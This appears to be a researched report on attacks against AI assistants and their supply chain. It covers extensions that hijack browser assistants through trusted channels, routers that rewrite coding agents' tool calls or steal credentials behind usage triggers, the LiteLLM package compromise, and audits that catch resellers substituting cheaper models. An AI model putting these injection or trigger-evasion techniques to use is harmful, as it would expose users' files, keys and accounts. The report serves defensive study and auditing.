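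The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) explains that each assistant has one part on the company's servers that determines what to do and another in the browser that can view the screen and carry out actions. The browser part accepts commands from one trusted web page. Weizman's extension took over that page and sent its own commands.

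| Product | What the extension could do | Bounty paid | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live in Chrome | Read local files, use the camera and microphone, take screenshots, leak the browser profile | $7,000 | January 2026 |
| Perplexity Comet | Control the agent, read local files, take screenshots, leak the browser profile and history | $7,000 | Not confirmed |
| Microsoft Edge | Control the agent | $5,000 | 2 July 2026 |
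| Opera Neon | Control the agent | $900 | Not confirmed |
| Claude in Chrome | Control the agent | $600 | Not confirmed |

The attacks on Edge, Opera Neon and Claude have short entries but could still cause harm, because an agent can do a great deal in accounts where the user is logged in. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, mentions a demonstration in which the extension forced an agent to summarise a user's emails and send them out. The severity ratings differ widely. The Edge flaw, CVE-2026-55945, scored 4.2, less than half Chrome's score.

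The findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude have no CVE entries and rest on Forever Security's account, although the bounties suggest that the vendors took the reports seriously. The Japanese software site 窓の杜 reported on 22 September that Chrome and Edge were already fixed (*たった1つの拡張機能で5つのWebブラウザーのAIを乗っ取れちゃう!?*, 2026). Trent likewise credits Google and Microsoft with patches but says only that the other vendors paid bounties, which doesn't establish that they fixed their products.

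### Confusing the sender with the origin

These assistants accepted instructions because the instructions came through the right web page, and did not check who had put them there. A browser identifies a page by its origin, essentially the site it came from, and a script that another extension runs inside the page can send messages under the same origin.

In Man-in-the-Prompt, ChatGPT treated whatever was in the chat box as the user's words. Claude's extension at first trusted any message from claude.ai, and later trusted any click there on the right kind of button. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses its authority on behalf of the wrong person.

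Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) traces such problems to weak separation between the parts of a browser. Browsers normally stop a script on one site from reading the user's data on another. An agent that works across all of the user's sites can bypass this protection by moving data between them, and each tool it receives, such as access to files or browsing history, adds another way around it.

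Anthropic's repairs to Claude's extension reduced the harm. They included a list of permitted tasks, which Malwarebytes says "changed what could be asked, but not who could ask it". LayerX recommended that the extension authenticate each message and make each approval valid for only one specific action.

### Why safety training is a weak defence

Safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse requests that are harmful in themselves. A request to summarise five emails and send the summary to a colleague is ordinary when the mailbox's owner makes it and theft when someone else does, but the model receives the same words in both cases. A model that refused all such requests would be useless as an email assistant.

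Trent reports that Weizman's method is called "Prompt Forcing". In ordinary prompt injection, the hostile text sits in a web page or an email, and providers can at least train models to be less likely to follow instructions found there. With prompt forcing, the extension sends the complete instruction through the assistant's trusted channel, so a model that follows it has not misread anything.

The forged click shows the limits of training even more clearly, because Anthropic, not the attacker, wrote all nine tasks, and their wording contains nothing suspicious for a model to notice. Manifold got the same result with three Anthropic models, Opus, Sonnet and Fable. Better training would not have fixed the problem, because the fault was in the software that accepted the click.

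In the ClaudeBleed tests, LayerX found that Claude consistently blocked some actions, such as sharing an organisation's Drive files with outsiders. LayerX did not establish whether this came from Claude's training or from rules in the software around it. When its researchers changed what the web page displayed so that sharing a file looked like a harmless action, Claude went ahead. Ax Sharma of Manifold told CyberScoop that the manipulation produced actions that "looked legitimate from the inside". Claude was judging the action by what it could see on the page, which the attacker controlled.

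In the attack on Chrome's Gemini panel, the inserted code used the panel's access to the camera and files directly, without sending Gemini a request that the model could have refused.

### Whether the user is already compromised

One objection to all of these demonstrations is that the victim must already have a malicious extension installed, and such an extension can do serious damage without any AI. In a separate report on malicious extensions, Unit 42 warns that broad access to browser data can let an extension intercept passwords and session information. Similarly, an extension that can read a person's Gmail page can steal the emails displayed there without using Gemini.

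The objection is not decisive, because browsers are designed to keep an installed extension from controlling everything. An extension can act only on the sites it has access to, and it should not be able to command another extension or the browser. The table compares what an extension can normally do with what the researchers achieved through an assistant.

| Target | Extension alone | Extension using an assistant |
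|---|---|---|
| Mail and online documents | Pages that it has permission to read | Whatever the assistant can open, including on sites the extension has no access to |
| Private code | Pages that it has permission to read | Code from a private GitHub repository, through Claude |
| Files on the computer | Normally out of reach | Readable through Comet, and through Chrome before the fix |
| Camera and microphone | Only with the user's consent | Started without consent through Chrome before the fix |
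| Actions in the user's name | Clicks and typing on pages it can reach | Whole tasks across several sites |

Taking over an assistant helps an extension most when the extension has little access of its own. In ClaudeBleed, an extension that could run a script on one site gained access to the user's mail, documents and code on others. An assistant also saves the attacker work. If an extension only copies emails, someone still has to search through them, whereas LayerX notes that an attacker could ask Gemini for a list of a company's customers or summaries of its calls.

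Google and Microsoft both paid for the reports and patched their browsers, even though the attacks require the victim to install an extension first. Unit 42 concedes that security specialists often find extension attacks uninteresting for that reason, but argues that AI browsers make the consequences more serious.

An extension may also become harmful after a user installs it. Unit 42 has seen criminals buy or hijack legitimate extensions and send malicious versions to existing users. Urban VPN's users similarly received its collection code through an automatic update. LayerX, though it sells protection against malicious extensions, says that 99% of enterprise users have at least one extension and 53% have more than ten.

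Earlier in 2026, Anthropic patched a separate flaw that had let any website silently send prompts to Claude's extension, so attackers could have targeted users who had no malicious extension or other malware installed.

The objection is strongest against Man-in-the-Prompt in an ordinary ChatGPT tab, where the extension could already read the conversation on the page. Even there, the attack lets the extension ask new questions through the user's account. The objection is weakest for Comet and Chrome's Gemini panel, where the extension accessed files on the computer that the browser should have blocked.

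The Hacker News recommended that people using Claude in Chrome turn off "Act without asking" and review any extension that can read or change data on claude.ai. Turning off that mode brings back the approval box, but another extension could still fake the click that starts a task, and the user would have to notice that the request was not their own.

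## Field measurements of API routers that alter commands or steal credentials

Researchers staged those attacks themselves, but there is evidence of real attacks through API routers. In April 2026, Liu and colleagues published a study in which they ran a coding agent through 428 routers and planted credentials in the traffic as bait for dishonest operators. They found nine routers that injected malicious code and another 17 that had carried planted cloud credentials which someone later used.

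The researchers bought access to 28 routers from Taobao and Xianyu, two Chinese online marketplaces, and from shops built on the e-commerce platform Shopify. They collected the other 400, all free, from public online communities.

### How the test worked

*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes the full paper's procedure. For each router, the researchers opened an account and connected a coding agent inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where a harmful command can't damage anything outside it. The agent worked through randomly selected tasks, some written for the study and others from TerminalBench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. These tasks led the model to make ordinary tool calls, such as running commands, installing software packages and changing files.

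The sandbox ran every tool call returned through the router and recorded unexpected network connections, file changes and unusual processes. A separate analysis agent then classified the suspicious runs as benign rewriting, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

Routers also edit traffic for legitimate reasons, so Liu and colleagues counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it rewrote a tool call to use a command or software package that an attacker controlled. A router that served a cheaper model or garbled an answer would not count.

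To detect theft, the researchers used canary credentials, which are monitored keys that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. The keys were for Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud platform. If a key passed through a router and was later used on AWS, someone had taken it. The researchers also planted the private key to a wallet holding a small amount of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which anyone with the key could spend.

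Canary credentials detect theft only when someone uses the stolen key. An operator who stored every key for later use, or recognised the canaries as bait, would have passed the test.

### What the routers did

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 (3.6%) | 8 (2.0%) |
| Hid the injection behind a trigger | 0 | 2 (0.5%) |
| Passed on an AWS credential that someone then used | 0 | 17 (4.3%) |
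| Passed on a wallet key that someone then used to take the money | 0 | 1 (0.3%) |

The two routers with triggers are among the eight free routers that injected code. The wallet held less than $50. All the routers that stole credentials were free, although the paper's abstract doesn't make this clear. Crosley at first wrote that 17 of the 28 paid routers had used planted credentials, then corrected the mistake in October.

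Some routers may appear in more than one row, so between 18 (4.2%) and 27 (6.3%) of the 428 did something hostile, depending on how many of the injecting routers also led to theft.

### How much the rates establish

Nine of the 428 routers, or 2.1%, were malicious. Free routers make up 93% of the sample, so this figure almost entirely reflects free services. The observed rate for paid routers is higher, at 3.6%, but that is only one router out of 28. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 18%, so malicious paid routers could be very rare or quite common. The interval for free routers, with eight malicious out of 400, is much narrower, from about 0.9% to 3.9%.

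The data therefore give no reason to think that paid routers are worse. If 2% of both free and paid routers injected code, a sample of 28 paid routers would include at least one that did about 43% of the time (1 − 0.98²⁸). The data also don't show that paid routers are less likely to steal credentials. If the free routers' 4.3% theft rate also applied to paid ones, a sample of 28 would contain no cases about 30% of the time.

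The one paid case proves that paying for a router doesn't guarantee unaltered tool calls. The researchers likewise conclude that paid access "improves service stability, but it does not prove tool-call integrity."

These calculations assume the routers were a random sample, which they weren't. Most came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones ran on two open-source templates, sub2api and new-api. The study excluded enterprise services and invitation-only routers, and it did not test OpenRouter, which it mentions as background. A rate measured among anonymous free services is weak evidence about a company with a public name, contracts and customers who could sue it.

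The study's 2.1% figure is also a share of routers, not of users or operators. One popular router could carry more traffic than hundreds of obscure ones, so the share of users affected could be much higher or lower. One person can run several routers under different names, so the share of operators may also differ.

### Why triggers defeat short tests

Two of the routers attacked only under certain conditions. One returned unaltered tool calls for a customer's first 50 requests, then began injecting code. The other attacked only when the agent was running commands without asking the user and the project was written in Rust or Go.

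A customer who tested the first router with ten requests would get all ten tool calls back intact, so the router would look harmless. A longer test would eventually set off its trigger, but length alone would not set off the second router's. A customer could send the second router thousands of requests about a project in Python, which doesn't set off its trigger, and see nothing wrong.

An operator can make an attack depend on anything visible in the traffic, such as the date or the subject of the conversation, so a tester has to guess which condition triggers it. The researchers conclude that "no fixed-length client test can guarantee that the router is benign." Limiting an attack to unattended sessions also makes it less likely that anyone will notice it.

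The researchers' own test has the same problem. They could find only the triggers that their tasks happened to set off, so at least nine routers in their sample were malicious. The later test in which Wu and colleagues found no injection could also have missed triggers that its tasks didn't set off.

### Chains of resellers

The router that a customer signs up with may not be the one that misbehaves. Crosley repeats the paper's example of a request that makes four hops. It goes from a developer to the Taobao reseller who sold them access, then to the larger aggregator that supplies the reseller, then to OpenRouter, and finally to the company hosting the model.

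The developer has entered only the reseller's address and can't see the other intermediaries. Good reviews of the reseller don't cover the aggregator behind it. The reseller can't vouch for the answers either, because it receives them from the aggregator and has no original to compare them with. One dishonest intermediary can corrupt the result. If each of three intermediaries had an independent 2% chance of injecting code, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 5.9%.

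This makes it harder to assign blame for the cases in the table. A test through one router also tests every service behind it, so the thief or attacker could have been a supplier that the router's operator knew nothing about. Several of the nine routers could have shared a malicious supplier.

Liu and colleagues ran two further studies of how unsuspecting users' traffic reaches people who shouldn't have it. In the first, they deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI API keys. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, they posted it on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups where people share API access. Strangers used the key to process 100 million tokens with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model. The traffic included more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and at least one session contained several other credentials.

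The researchers could not always tell whether a router operator had added the key to a pool of accounts for customers or someone with no connection to routers was using it directly. The study therefore shows how much use a leaked key can attract, but not how much of that use comes from resale.

For the second study, the researchers set up decoy relays with weak passwords or known security holes, using 20 domains and 20 separate IP addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 IP addresses. Many of these were probably automated scans, which any exposed server attracts. More importantly, other people also began sending real work through the decoys.

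The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens and 13 gigabytes of prompts and responses. This traffic included 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or computers and exposed 99 different credentials. The researchers kept only summary data and scrambled identifiers, but a criminal running the same relays could have read everything and inserted commands for the agent to run in any of the 440 sessions.

An operator who sends customers' requests through a relay without its owner's permission is being dishonest, but may not mean to harm the customers. Their code and passwords still pass through a stranger's computer. The customers configured only the first router, so they would have had no way to know that the decoys were involved.

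### Sessions that approve every command

Of the 440 Codex sessions, 401 (91%) ran with automatic approval, which programmers often call "YOLO mode". In this mode the harness carries out each tool call without asking the user, so an attacker would not have needed triggers or disguise to exploit these sessions.

The 91% figure covers people whose work reached a badly secured relay, and they may be less careful than other programmers. But Fu and colleagues say that most users of coding agents choose the highest level of autonomy, because constant approval requests cancel out much of the time the agent saves.

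Liu and colleagues also tested whether the software around the model would detect an altered tool call. They built a malicious router and sent 1,000 requests for each type of attack through four agent frameworks, including Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. None of the frameworks checked whether the tool call matched the provider's original. The altered calls arrived in a valid format in 100% of ordinary injections and 99.6% of attacks that swapped a software package. A permission request or a sandbox might still stop a validly formatted command from running.

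In July 2026 Fu and colleagues measured what happens after an altered tool call reaches an agent. They wrote 400 malicious calls, 100 for each of four purposes: running hostile code, adding bugs, stealing private data and installing compromised software. They also recorded sessions in which an agent tried to fix one of three real bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark based on public software projects. They then replayed the model's recorded answers with one malicious call inserted, so they could attribute any change in the agent's behaviour to that call. Testing every call on every bug took 1,200 runs for each combination of agent and settings.

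The insertions came in four levels of subtlety. The least subtle replaced the model's whole response with the malicious call. The second added the call to an otherwise unchanged response, and the third also rewrote the explanation to match. In the subtlest, the router generated a new response that blended the model's normal wording with the malicious action.

Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the malicious calls at any level of subtlety. Because even the crudest version always succeeded, the experiment can't show whether subtlety would help an attacker.

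In one run, the agent was fixing a false alarm in SQLFluff, a tool that checks database code. After the agent read the relevant rule and its tests, the router inserted a command to download and run a program from the internet. The command had nothing to do with the bug, but the agent carried it out without review.

More restrictive settings did not help either. Claude Code's plan mode works by instructing the model to read files without changing anything, but the router adds its command after the model has answered. Some agents have an automated reviewer that checks risky actions, but in this experiment the review requests went through the same router, which could tamper with them too.

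Fu and colleagues left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions one at a time, because they were studying automated behaviour. They therefore did not measure how often a programmer would catch a malicious command. A programmer might notice a strange download during a simple bug fix but miss a faulty line in a long file, especially if the router had also rewritten the model's explanation.

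Programmers who check only whether the bug is fixed are unlikely to notice the attack. When Fu and colleagues ran Claude Code with four models, inserting a malicious call lowered the rate of successful fixes by less than one percentage point for the two DeepSeek models and by about seven points for the Kimi and Qwen models.

The researchers also tried two other protections. A list of permitted websites and software packages blocked 31% to 44% of the malicious calls, depending on how subtle the calls were. A similar filter did much better in Liu and colleagues' tests, but only against attackers who did not plan for it. A second model that reviewed each action blocked 39% to 64%. The researchers connected this model directly to its provider so that the malicious router could not interfere with it.

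Both protections also stopped legitimate work. Between 30% and 44% of what the list blocked was harmless. The review system never passed edits to existing files to the reviewing models. These edits made up 49 of the 400 malicious calls, so part of the models' failure came from how the system selected calls to check.

Fu and colleagues ran each combination of bug and malicious call only once per setting, and three bugs are a narrow sample of programming work. They also wrote the malicious calls themselves instead of collecting them from real routers. The percentages might change under other conditions, but all four agents would probably still fail, because none of them can check whether a tool call came from the model or the router.

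### LiteLLM and the compromise of an honest router

A company can avoid strangers' routers by installing one on its own servers, such as LiteLLM, a widely used open-source router, and supplying it with the company's provider keys. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) reports 95 million downloads of LiteLLM in one month. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so far fewer organisations use it.

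On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public index people use to install Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes code that searched a computer for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted them and sent them to a web address resembling LiteLLM's. FutureSearch, the research company that first alerted PyPI, reports in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the code could also spread through Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of servers that companies manage together.

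PyPI blocked the two versions after about 40 minutes, and they were gone by 16:00 UTC. Someone used the owner's account to close the public report of the problem while hundreds of automated accounts flooded the discussion. FutureSearch took this as a sign that the attackers controlled the author's accounts.

The attack mainly endangered people whose systems automatically installed the newest version. Some may not have chosen to install LiteLLM, because other AI software can install it as a component. LiteLLM says the attack did not affect its hosted service or its official Docker image, a ready-made package in which the version of each component is set in advance.

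In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, and its chief technology officer, Jaff, trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its code. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a specific version, so its build system ran a compromised copy. That copy could read the credentials for publishing new releases because LiteLLM stored them in the same environment.

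Liu and colleagues instead attribute the attack to dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's public package in place of a private one with the same name. Help Net Security repeats this. LiteLLM's account is more convincing because the company had access to the build system, and GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Litellm package* also traces the attack to Trivy. Dholakia and Jaff still present LiteLLM's account as their current understanding rather than a final finding.

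The paper also treats the incident as an example of large-scale command injection, because the attackers had placed code in the part of LiteLLM that handles requests. They could have rewritten tool calls from there, but the company's notice describes only the theft of secrets.

Attackers can also exploit mistakes in genuine releases. Several such flaws came to light later in 2026.

| Flaw | Who could exploit it | What it exposed | Severity out of 10 |
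|---|---|---|---|
| Database flaw, April | Anyone who could reach the router | The router's database, including stored credentials | 9.3 |
| Login bypass, June | Anyone who could reach the router, under certain conditions | Management functions | 9.5 |
| Plugin access flaw, July | Anyone who could reach the router | Tools connected through MCP | 8.8 |
| Key exposure, August | Anyone with an account on the router | Provider keys and other secrets | 6.5 |

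The April flaw was a SQL injection, which lets an outsider insert commands into a database query. Dholakia and Jaffer's *Security Update* explains that someone reported it through the company's reward programme, and that LiteLLM released a fix before announcing the flaw. ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM* (2026), citing the security company Sysdig, reports that attackers tried to exploit it about 36 hours after a public database listed it. Intruder records that CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 8 May.

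This database flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. After the March attack, LiteLLM had advised users to stay on a version it had checked, such as 1.82.6, and then released 1.83.0 as a clean replacement. Neither version contained the attackers' code, but both had the database flaw, so a company that followed the advice would have had to update again within weeks.

The June flaw has the highest severity score, but GitLab notes that most installations were not affected, because other software in front of the router often blocks the attack. OSV lists the June score in *PYSEC-2026-388* (2026) and the July score in *PYSEC-2026-3479* (2026). The July flaw let someone without a valid LiteLLM key start a session with the router's connected tools.

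The August flaw let any user of a company's router redirect a request to their own server and receive the company's provider key with it. LiteLLM had tried to prevent this by blocking certain settings, but its blocklist was incomplete. GitLab lists a very similar flaw from 2024, in which a user could make the router send its OpenAI key to an outside address. Crosley describes another variant that LiteLLM fixed in April 2026 and announced in September.

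GitLab's list contains 14 distinct flaws for 2026, not counting the malicious releases, compared with six for 2025 and eight for 2024. The March attack and LiteLLM's reward programme both gave researchers reason to look harder, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the software got worse. Closed routers may have similar flaws that outsiders never hear about.

NixOS lists the August flaw with a score of 6.5, well below the other three, partly because an attacker needs an account on the router. That requirement offers less protection in a company that gives every employee and contractor an account, since any of them could have taken the company's shared keys.

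## Audits of whether resellers deliver the model they advertise

A reseller can also cheat its customers by answering with a cheaper model than the one they paid for. Customers are unlikely to notice this model substitution, because the cheaper model's answers often look much like the real one's and the reseller controls the model name returned with them. To check, an outsider has to send the same requests to the reseller and to the official endpoint, then determine whether the answers differ by more than chance.

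Some difference in outputs is normal even when a reseller runs the advertised model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran their own copies of two open models and compared the outputs with those from several commercial hosts. Even with randomness turned off, the outputs never matched exactly across 100 prompts. Auditors therefore look for patterns across many answers.

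### How an outsider compares two endpoints

Asking the model what it is, the simplest check, rarely helps. The models that Cai and colleagues questioned gave only a family name and a developer, and a hidden instruction to claim another identity usually changed those answers.

A better test is to run a benchmark of questions with known answers on both the reseller's endpoint and the official one, then compare the scores. This exposes a much weaker model but not a slightly altered one. For example, a host can save money by quantising a model, which means storing its weights with less precision. In Cai and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge benchmark and its quantised version scored 77.8%.

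In fingerprinting, the auditor first asks many known models a fixed set of questions. A program learns to tell the models apart by their answers, then finds the one whose answers are closest to the reseller's. LLMmap, a published fingerprinting tool, expresses closeness as a distance, so the auditor can see which model matched and how well. The tool can only match models on its reference list, so it cannot correctly identify a reseller's model that isn't on the list.

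A distribution test needs only the official model for comparison. It starts from the assumption that both endpoints' answers come from the same probability distribution and checks whether the data contradict this. Model Equality Testing (MET), a published method, uses a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy. If x and x′ are answers from the official endpoint, y and y′ are answers from the reseller, and k measures how similar two texts are, then:

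MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here E means the average. If both endpoints serve the same model in the same way, answers from different endpoints are as similar as answers from one endpoint, and the result is zero. Real samples never give exactly zero, so the auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups many times. If fewer than 5% of these random splits give a value at least as large as the original split did, the auditor concludes that the endpoints differ.

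*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a cheaper test that needs only very short answers. The test repeatedly asks a model to choose from a small set, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they choose most often, even when told to choose at random, so the counts identify them. An audit with five such questions, each asked 50 times, cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models priced.

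Token counts, response times and account balances provide indirect evidence. If a reseller reports far more input tokens than the official API does for the same question, either someone has added text to the question or the count is wrong.

### How often the tests are wrong

Zhang and colleagues measured the error rates of LLMmap and MET on six endpoints they built themselves. Three served the advertised model. The other three served a small open model in place of GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-flash in place of Gemini-2.0-flash, and DeepSeek's ordinary chat model in place of its reasoning model.

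| Test | Correct decisions | Honest endpoints wrongly flagged | Substitutes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 96.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| MET | 88.3% | 4.7% | 18.7% |

Other methods also identify known models accurately. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise 24 models from the form and correctness of their answers. On the official endpoints of four leading models, the classifiers matched 96% to 98% of individual answers to the correct model.

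Miao and colleagues' test was correct in more than 99.5% of audits for each of the four models they examined most closely. Each average includes 15 substitute models for every honest endpoint, so false alarms barely affect it. A test that caught every substitute but wrongly flagged 5% of honest endpoints would still score 99.7%.

Real resellers are harder to test than these controlled endpoints because they can use a different model for only some requests, or recognise well-known benchmark questions and send just those to the real model. Cai and colleagues found that when 20% of a large model's answers came from its quantised version, MET flagged the mixture about as often as it would raise a false alarm.

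An honest reseller can also fail an audit. Miao and colleagues found that, for some models, even minor changes to settings could cause the correct model to be flagged. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that auditors who compare a service with a single reference copy can mistake a legitimate hosting choice for substitution. *KBF* (2026), which proposes another test, warns that false alarms can implicate honest relays.

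### Three shadow APIs

Zhang and colleagues identified 17 shadow APIs by searching the published code of research papers for the APIs' web addresses. Fifteen of them had no transparent, verifiable operator. A laboratory at a Chinese university had set up one of these fifteen, where some models were labelled "Unknown sources". Four of the 17 have since closed.

The researchers then audited three services, labelled A, E and H, between September and December 2025. They chose these for their popularity, accessibility and range of models, so the results do not extend to the other 14. They tested eight models at each service, for a total of 24 endpoints.

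LLMmap matched 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%) to a model other than the advertised one. Another three matched the advertised model, but at an unusually large distance. A false alarm rate of 3% would produce fewer than one mismatch on average among 24 endpoints that served the advertised model, so test error alone is unlikely to explain the 11 mismatches.

| Advertised model | Closest match in LLMmap |
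|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o at A; Qwen2.5-7B at H |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B at A and E |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 at H |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash at A and E |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An earlier DeepSeek version at A; Gemma-2-9B at H |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat at A and H |

Some of these matches are consistent with resellers substituting cheaper models to save money. Service H charged 9% more than the official price for GPT-4o-mini, while its answers resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. But four of the 11 endpoints matched a model with a higher official price than the advertised one, which a reseller trying to save money would have no reason to use. Zhang and colleagues describe one of these, the Gemini match at service A, as a cheaper model, although it has a higher price than the advertised model in their own price list.

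It is also doubtful that the two services matched to GLM-4-9B, a small open model, were using it in place of GPT-5. They scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, while Qwen2.5-7B, which is similar in size to GLM-4-9B, solved just 3.3% of the problems when the researchers tested it. LLMmap also measured much larger distances for the two services than for the official GPT-5, which could happen if the real model was missing from its list of 60. MET found that both services differed from the official one too. They were probably not serving GPT-5 in its ordinary form, but the evidence doesn't establish what they served.

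Gemini-2.5-flash passed the fingerprint test at all three services, but its accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 83.82% at the official endpoint to about 37% at each service. On a set of legal questions, it fell by 40 to 43 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services used the real model but disabled or sharply reduced the reasoning it does before answering, to save money.

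That may not be the whole explanation. DeepSeek-Chat, which answers without such reasoning, got about 73% on the same medical questions through its official endpoint. The three services also agreed with the official answers at almost identical rates, between 49.57% and 49.65%. A shared supplier would explain this, and so would a setting all three handled the same way. Zhang and colleagues say the cause can't be established from the scores alone.

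MET detected a significant difference between the two sets of answers in 40 of the researchers' 66 comparisons, but it missed at least one large difference. It did not flag Gemini-2.5-pro at service A, where the model scored 40 percentage points lower on AIME 2025 than through the official API. This is a reason to run several kinds of test.

Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between an endpoint's price and its loss of accuracy, and concluded that price is not even a weak guide to quality. But their comparison covered only 24 endpoints from three services, so they could easily have missed a real relationship.

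### Safety tests through a reseller

Zhang and colleagues also sent the three services harmful requests from two standard collections, JailbreakBench and AdvBench, disguised by four published methods for getting around a model's refusals. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers, giving higher scores to more harmful ones. The table gives the clearest differences for two models, each under one of the four methods.

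| Model | Collection | Official score | Reseller score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | JailbreakBench | 0.90 | 0.67 to 0.68 at all three |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | AdvBench | 0.95 | About 0.82 at all three |
| GPT-5-mini | JailbreakBench | 0.02 | 0.04 at A |
| GPT-5-mini | AdvBench | 0.01 | 0.05 at A |

Gemini-2.5-flash scored lower through every service than it did officially, with every method and on both collections. With one method, GPT-5-mini looked more harmful through service A than it did officially, but with another method on JailbreakBench it looked much less harmful through A and E. DeepSeek-Chat's scores also rose in some tests and fell in others, but they were closer to the official ones.

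GPT-5-mini's average score on AdvBench rose fivefold, but the increase of 0.04 is equivalent to only about two fully harmful answers in 50 requests. Gemini's score fell by much more, though not necessarily because the model refused more often. The score also depended on whether an answer was valid, so garbled or incomplete answers could have lowered it. This explanation is plausible because the same three Gemini endpoints also did badly on medicine and law.

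A safety test run through a reseller may measure a different model from the one advertised, or the advertised model under altered settings. A researcher who tested Gemini-2.5-flash this way would have underestimated how harmful the official model's answers could be. Someone who tested GPT-5-mini through service A might have reported an attack as more effective than it was against the official endpoint.

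### Gateways that differ from one model to the next

Lin and colleagues tested 10 commercial gateways by classifying each answer separately, which can reveal differences that affect only part of the traffic. For GPT-5, their classifier recognised 97% of official answers. It also recognised 97% of the answers from one gateway, but only 48%, 35% and 13% from others.

A gateway's score could vary widely between models. The gateway that scored 35% for GPT-5 scored 86% for GPT-4o and 90% for Gemini-2.5-pro, so a customer who checked only GPT-4o would have had little reason to suspect the GPT-5 service.

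These percentages don't directly measure the share of substituted answers, because the classifier relies partly on features, such as the number and length of reasoning steps, that a gateway could change by adding its own instructions.

Lin and colleagues also ran a 25-turn conversation in which the user gave the model a profession and a favourite toy, changed the toy midway, and asked about both at the end. GPT-4o answered correctly at every checkpoint in all five official runs. Through one gateway, the model passed the second-to-last checkpoint in only one of five runs and the last in only two. The gateway could have substituted a weaker model, or it could have used the advertised model but silently dropped the earlier part of the conversation to save tokens.

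### Twenty services selling newer models

In October 2026 Wu and colleagues tested 20 services offering GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They looked for services with English-language sites that accepted cards or PayPal. Zhang and colleagues' sample came from research code and consisted mostly of services taking Chinese payment methods, so the two samples have different biases. Ten of Wu and colleagues' 20 services charged less than the official price, nine charged about the same and one charged more.

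The researchers built on *KBF*, which tests models on facts near the limit of their knowledge. For each model, they selected 25 questions that the official model usually answered correctly and at least two of three cheaper models usually got wrong. They asked each question five times and compared the share of correct answers with the official model's share. They flagged a service if either model's accuracy differed significantly from the official figure, or if the difference was close to significant and at least 20 percentage points.

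Seven of the 10 cheap services were flagged, compared with two of the other 10. If price made no difference, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about 7% of the time (p = 0.07). This is above the usual 5% threshold, so the result suggests but does not establish that cheap services are worse. The researchers had expanded the sample after seeing results from a pilot with four cheap services. A second analysis gave p = 0.02, but they added it after the main test missed the threshold and say it should not count as stronger evidence.

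Some of the differences were too large to be noise. Opus 5 answered 41% and 42% of questions correctly at two cheap services, compared with 99% to 100% when accessed officially. Other differences were small, and one flag was for a gap of less than 6 percentage points.

The researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later. They flagged six services in both rounds, three only in the first and two only in the second. One of the two newly flagged services charged full price and had matched the official Astra in the first round, but now scored 25 percentage points lower. It sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded or that the 2026 Super Bowl had not yet been played, and at other times answered the same questions correctly. This would fit a service that sent part of its traffic to an older model.

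### Substitutes that pass the test

A service that isn't flagged may still be substituting models. To find out how much substitution their test would miss, Wu and colleagues mixed official answers with answers from cheaper models and ran 1,000 simulated audits of each mixture. The table gives the percentage of audits that produced a flag.

| Advertised model | Substitute | 10% replaced | 25% replaced | 50% replaced | All replaced |
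|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Luna | 2.1 | 54.2 | 99.5 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0.0 | 4.0 | 77.7 | 100 |

A reseller could replace a quarter of its Astra answers with answers from Luna, a cheaper related model, and go undetected 96% of the time. Luna's knowledge extends to a later date than Astra's, so questions about recent events can't tell the two apart. The real detection rates are probably lower, because the researchers chose the questions using the same cheaper-model answers they used to measure detection.

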